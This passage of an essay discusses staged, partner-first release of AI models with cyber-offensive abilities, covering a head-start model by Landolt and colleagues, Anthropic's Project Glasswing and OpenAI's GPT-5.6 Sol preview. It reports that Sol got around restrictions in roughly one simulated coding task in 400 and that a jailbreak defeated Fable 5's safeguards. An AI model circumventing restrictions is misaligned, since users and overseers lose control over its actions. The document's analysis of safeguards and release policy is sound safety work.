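Releasing the model to attackers and defenders at the same time speeds up attackers more. On average, repairs come before attacks only if defenders get a head start. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for two simultaneous flaws is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. For a single flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks.

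The finding that a head start helps is more reliable than the estimate of how long it should be. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates at random, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases. But nobody knows how much is lost by delaying either, and they chose a value at which neither immediate release nor permanent secrecy was best. They describe the conversion into days as approximate.

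The equation also assumes, generously, that the developer gives the defenders' welfare full weight in its decision. A company that gave it less weight would choose a shorter head start, as Landolt and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out rival developers and the possibility that a partner leaks access to an attacker.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their software. There was good reason for caution. Landolt and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete a multi-step simulated network intrusion from start to finish.

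The best evidence that defenders used their head start well comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This count doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many of them attackers would have found, but Mozilla fixed each one before outsiders could use the same model to look for it.

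The programme does not fit the theory neatly. Anthropic's June releases relied on safeguards, which were stricter in the public Fable 5 than in Mythos 5, rather than simply giving the public the same abilities after a fixed period. This can keep attackers behind for as long as the safeguards hold, while letting everyone else use the model for other purposes. A jailbreak can remove that protection at any time, and the government suspended Fable 5 within days because of one.

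A rival developer can also end the partners' head start. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and claimed that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, doubted that Sol was as strong overall and guessed that it was about a third of the way from earlier models to Mythos. Even so, Anthropic alone could not have guaranteed its partners a head start of 168 days, because other developers were approaching the same abilities on their own schedules.

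### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the US government had requested this limited release, and the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that there were 20. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

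A thirteen-day preview is far too short to provide the head start that Landolt and colleagues describe, since users take about nine weeks just to install a fix. The preview makes more sense as a final test of the product. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped legitimate users from doing normal work, and it continued testing with outside experts.

A preview of this size can reveal common failures. Mowshowitz calculates from OpenAI's system card that in simulated coding work, Sol got around restrictions in ways a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. If 20 partners each gave it 100 independent tasks, they would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one such failure. For a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, the chance would be 0.2%.

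Trusted partners also can't reveal much about misuse, because OpenAI trusted them not to attempt it. The preview could show that the safeguards blocked a bank's security team too often, but finding out whether they stopped criminals would require testers who acted like criminals. The results may have helped OpenAI adjust its safeguards, but its announcement did not name any result that would delay the wider release, which OpenAI already expected "in the coming weeks". As with the first stage of Estonia's school programme, it is unclear whether a bad result could have stopped the next stage.

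There was also a case for skipping the preview. The security company Irregular tested Sol and found its offensive abilities equal to or slightly better than those of GPT-5.5, which was already available. OpenAI's own tests suggested Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI's safeguards could distinguish defence from attack, releasing Sol as early as possible would probably make the world safer, because defenders needed to start work.

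His argument seems to contradict *The Oracle's Gambit* because the two start from different assumptions. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that a public release gives attackers everything the model can do. If safeguards withhold the offensive abilities, defenders keep an advantage even after the release. The decision on Sol therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked against people trying to defeat them. OpenAI had run automated attacks on them for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, which is better evidence of how well they worked than 13 days with friendly companies.

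### Who gets access first

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them. Fortune (2026) reported both this objection and OpenAI's hope that cooperating would lead to a repeatable process for future releases. The objection is partly self-interested, since OpenAI loses sales during a preview, but the people it mentions do lose out while access is limited.

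It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the partners as government-approved, and Mowshowitz wrote that only those the White House had specifically approved got access. A developer might favour its largest customers, while a government might favour its political allies. Whoever chooses, the selected companies can build products on the new model before their competitors, even if nobody intended to favour them. OpenAI's announcement did not name the partners, so outsiders could not check for favouritism.

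Anthropic chose the partners that could use Mythos through Project Glasswing. Neowin contrasts this restriction to a few companies with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers thousands of verified developers more useful cyber abilities than ordinary users get. Verification is fairer than invitation because a small software company that no AI developer would choose as a partner can still pass an identity check.

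Admitting more organisations is also riskier. Suppose that each organisation in a programme has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak is then 2% with 20 organisations and 86% with 2,000. The fairest programme may therefore also give defenders the shortest head start. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the strongest abilities to fewer organisations, as OpenAI did when it reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.

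People without access to a model can sometimes get the same protection as those who have it. Mozilla's repairs protect everyone who installs the updated Firefox, including people who will never use Mythos. This is a good reason to give access first to organisations that maintain widely used software, whatever their size or their value as customers. Doing so helps a hospital much less if it runs programs written for it alone, because nobody else will repair them. Such a hospital needs its own access or help from someone who has it, and has little chance of getting either if the criteria for choosing partners remain secret.
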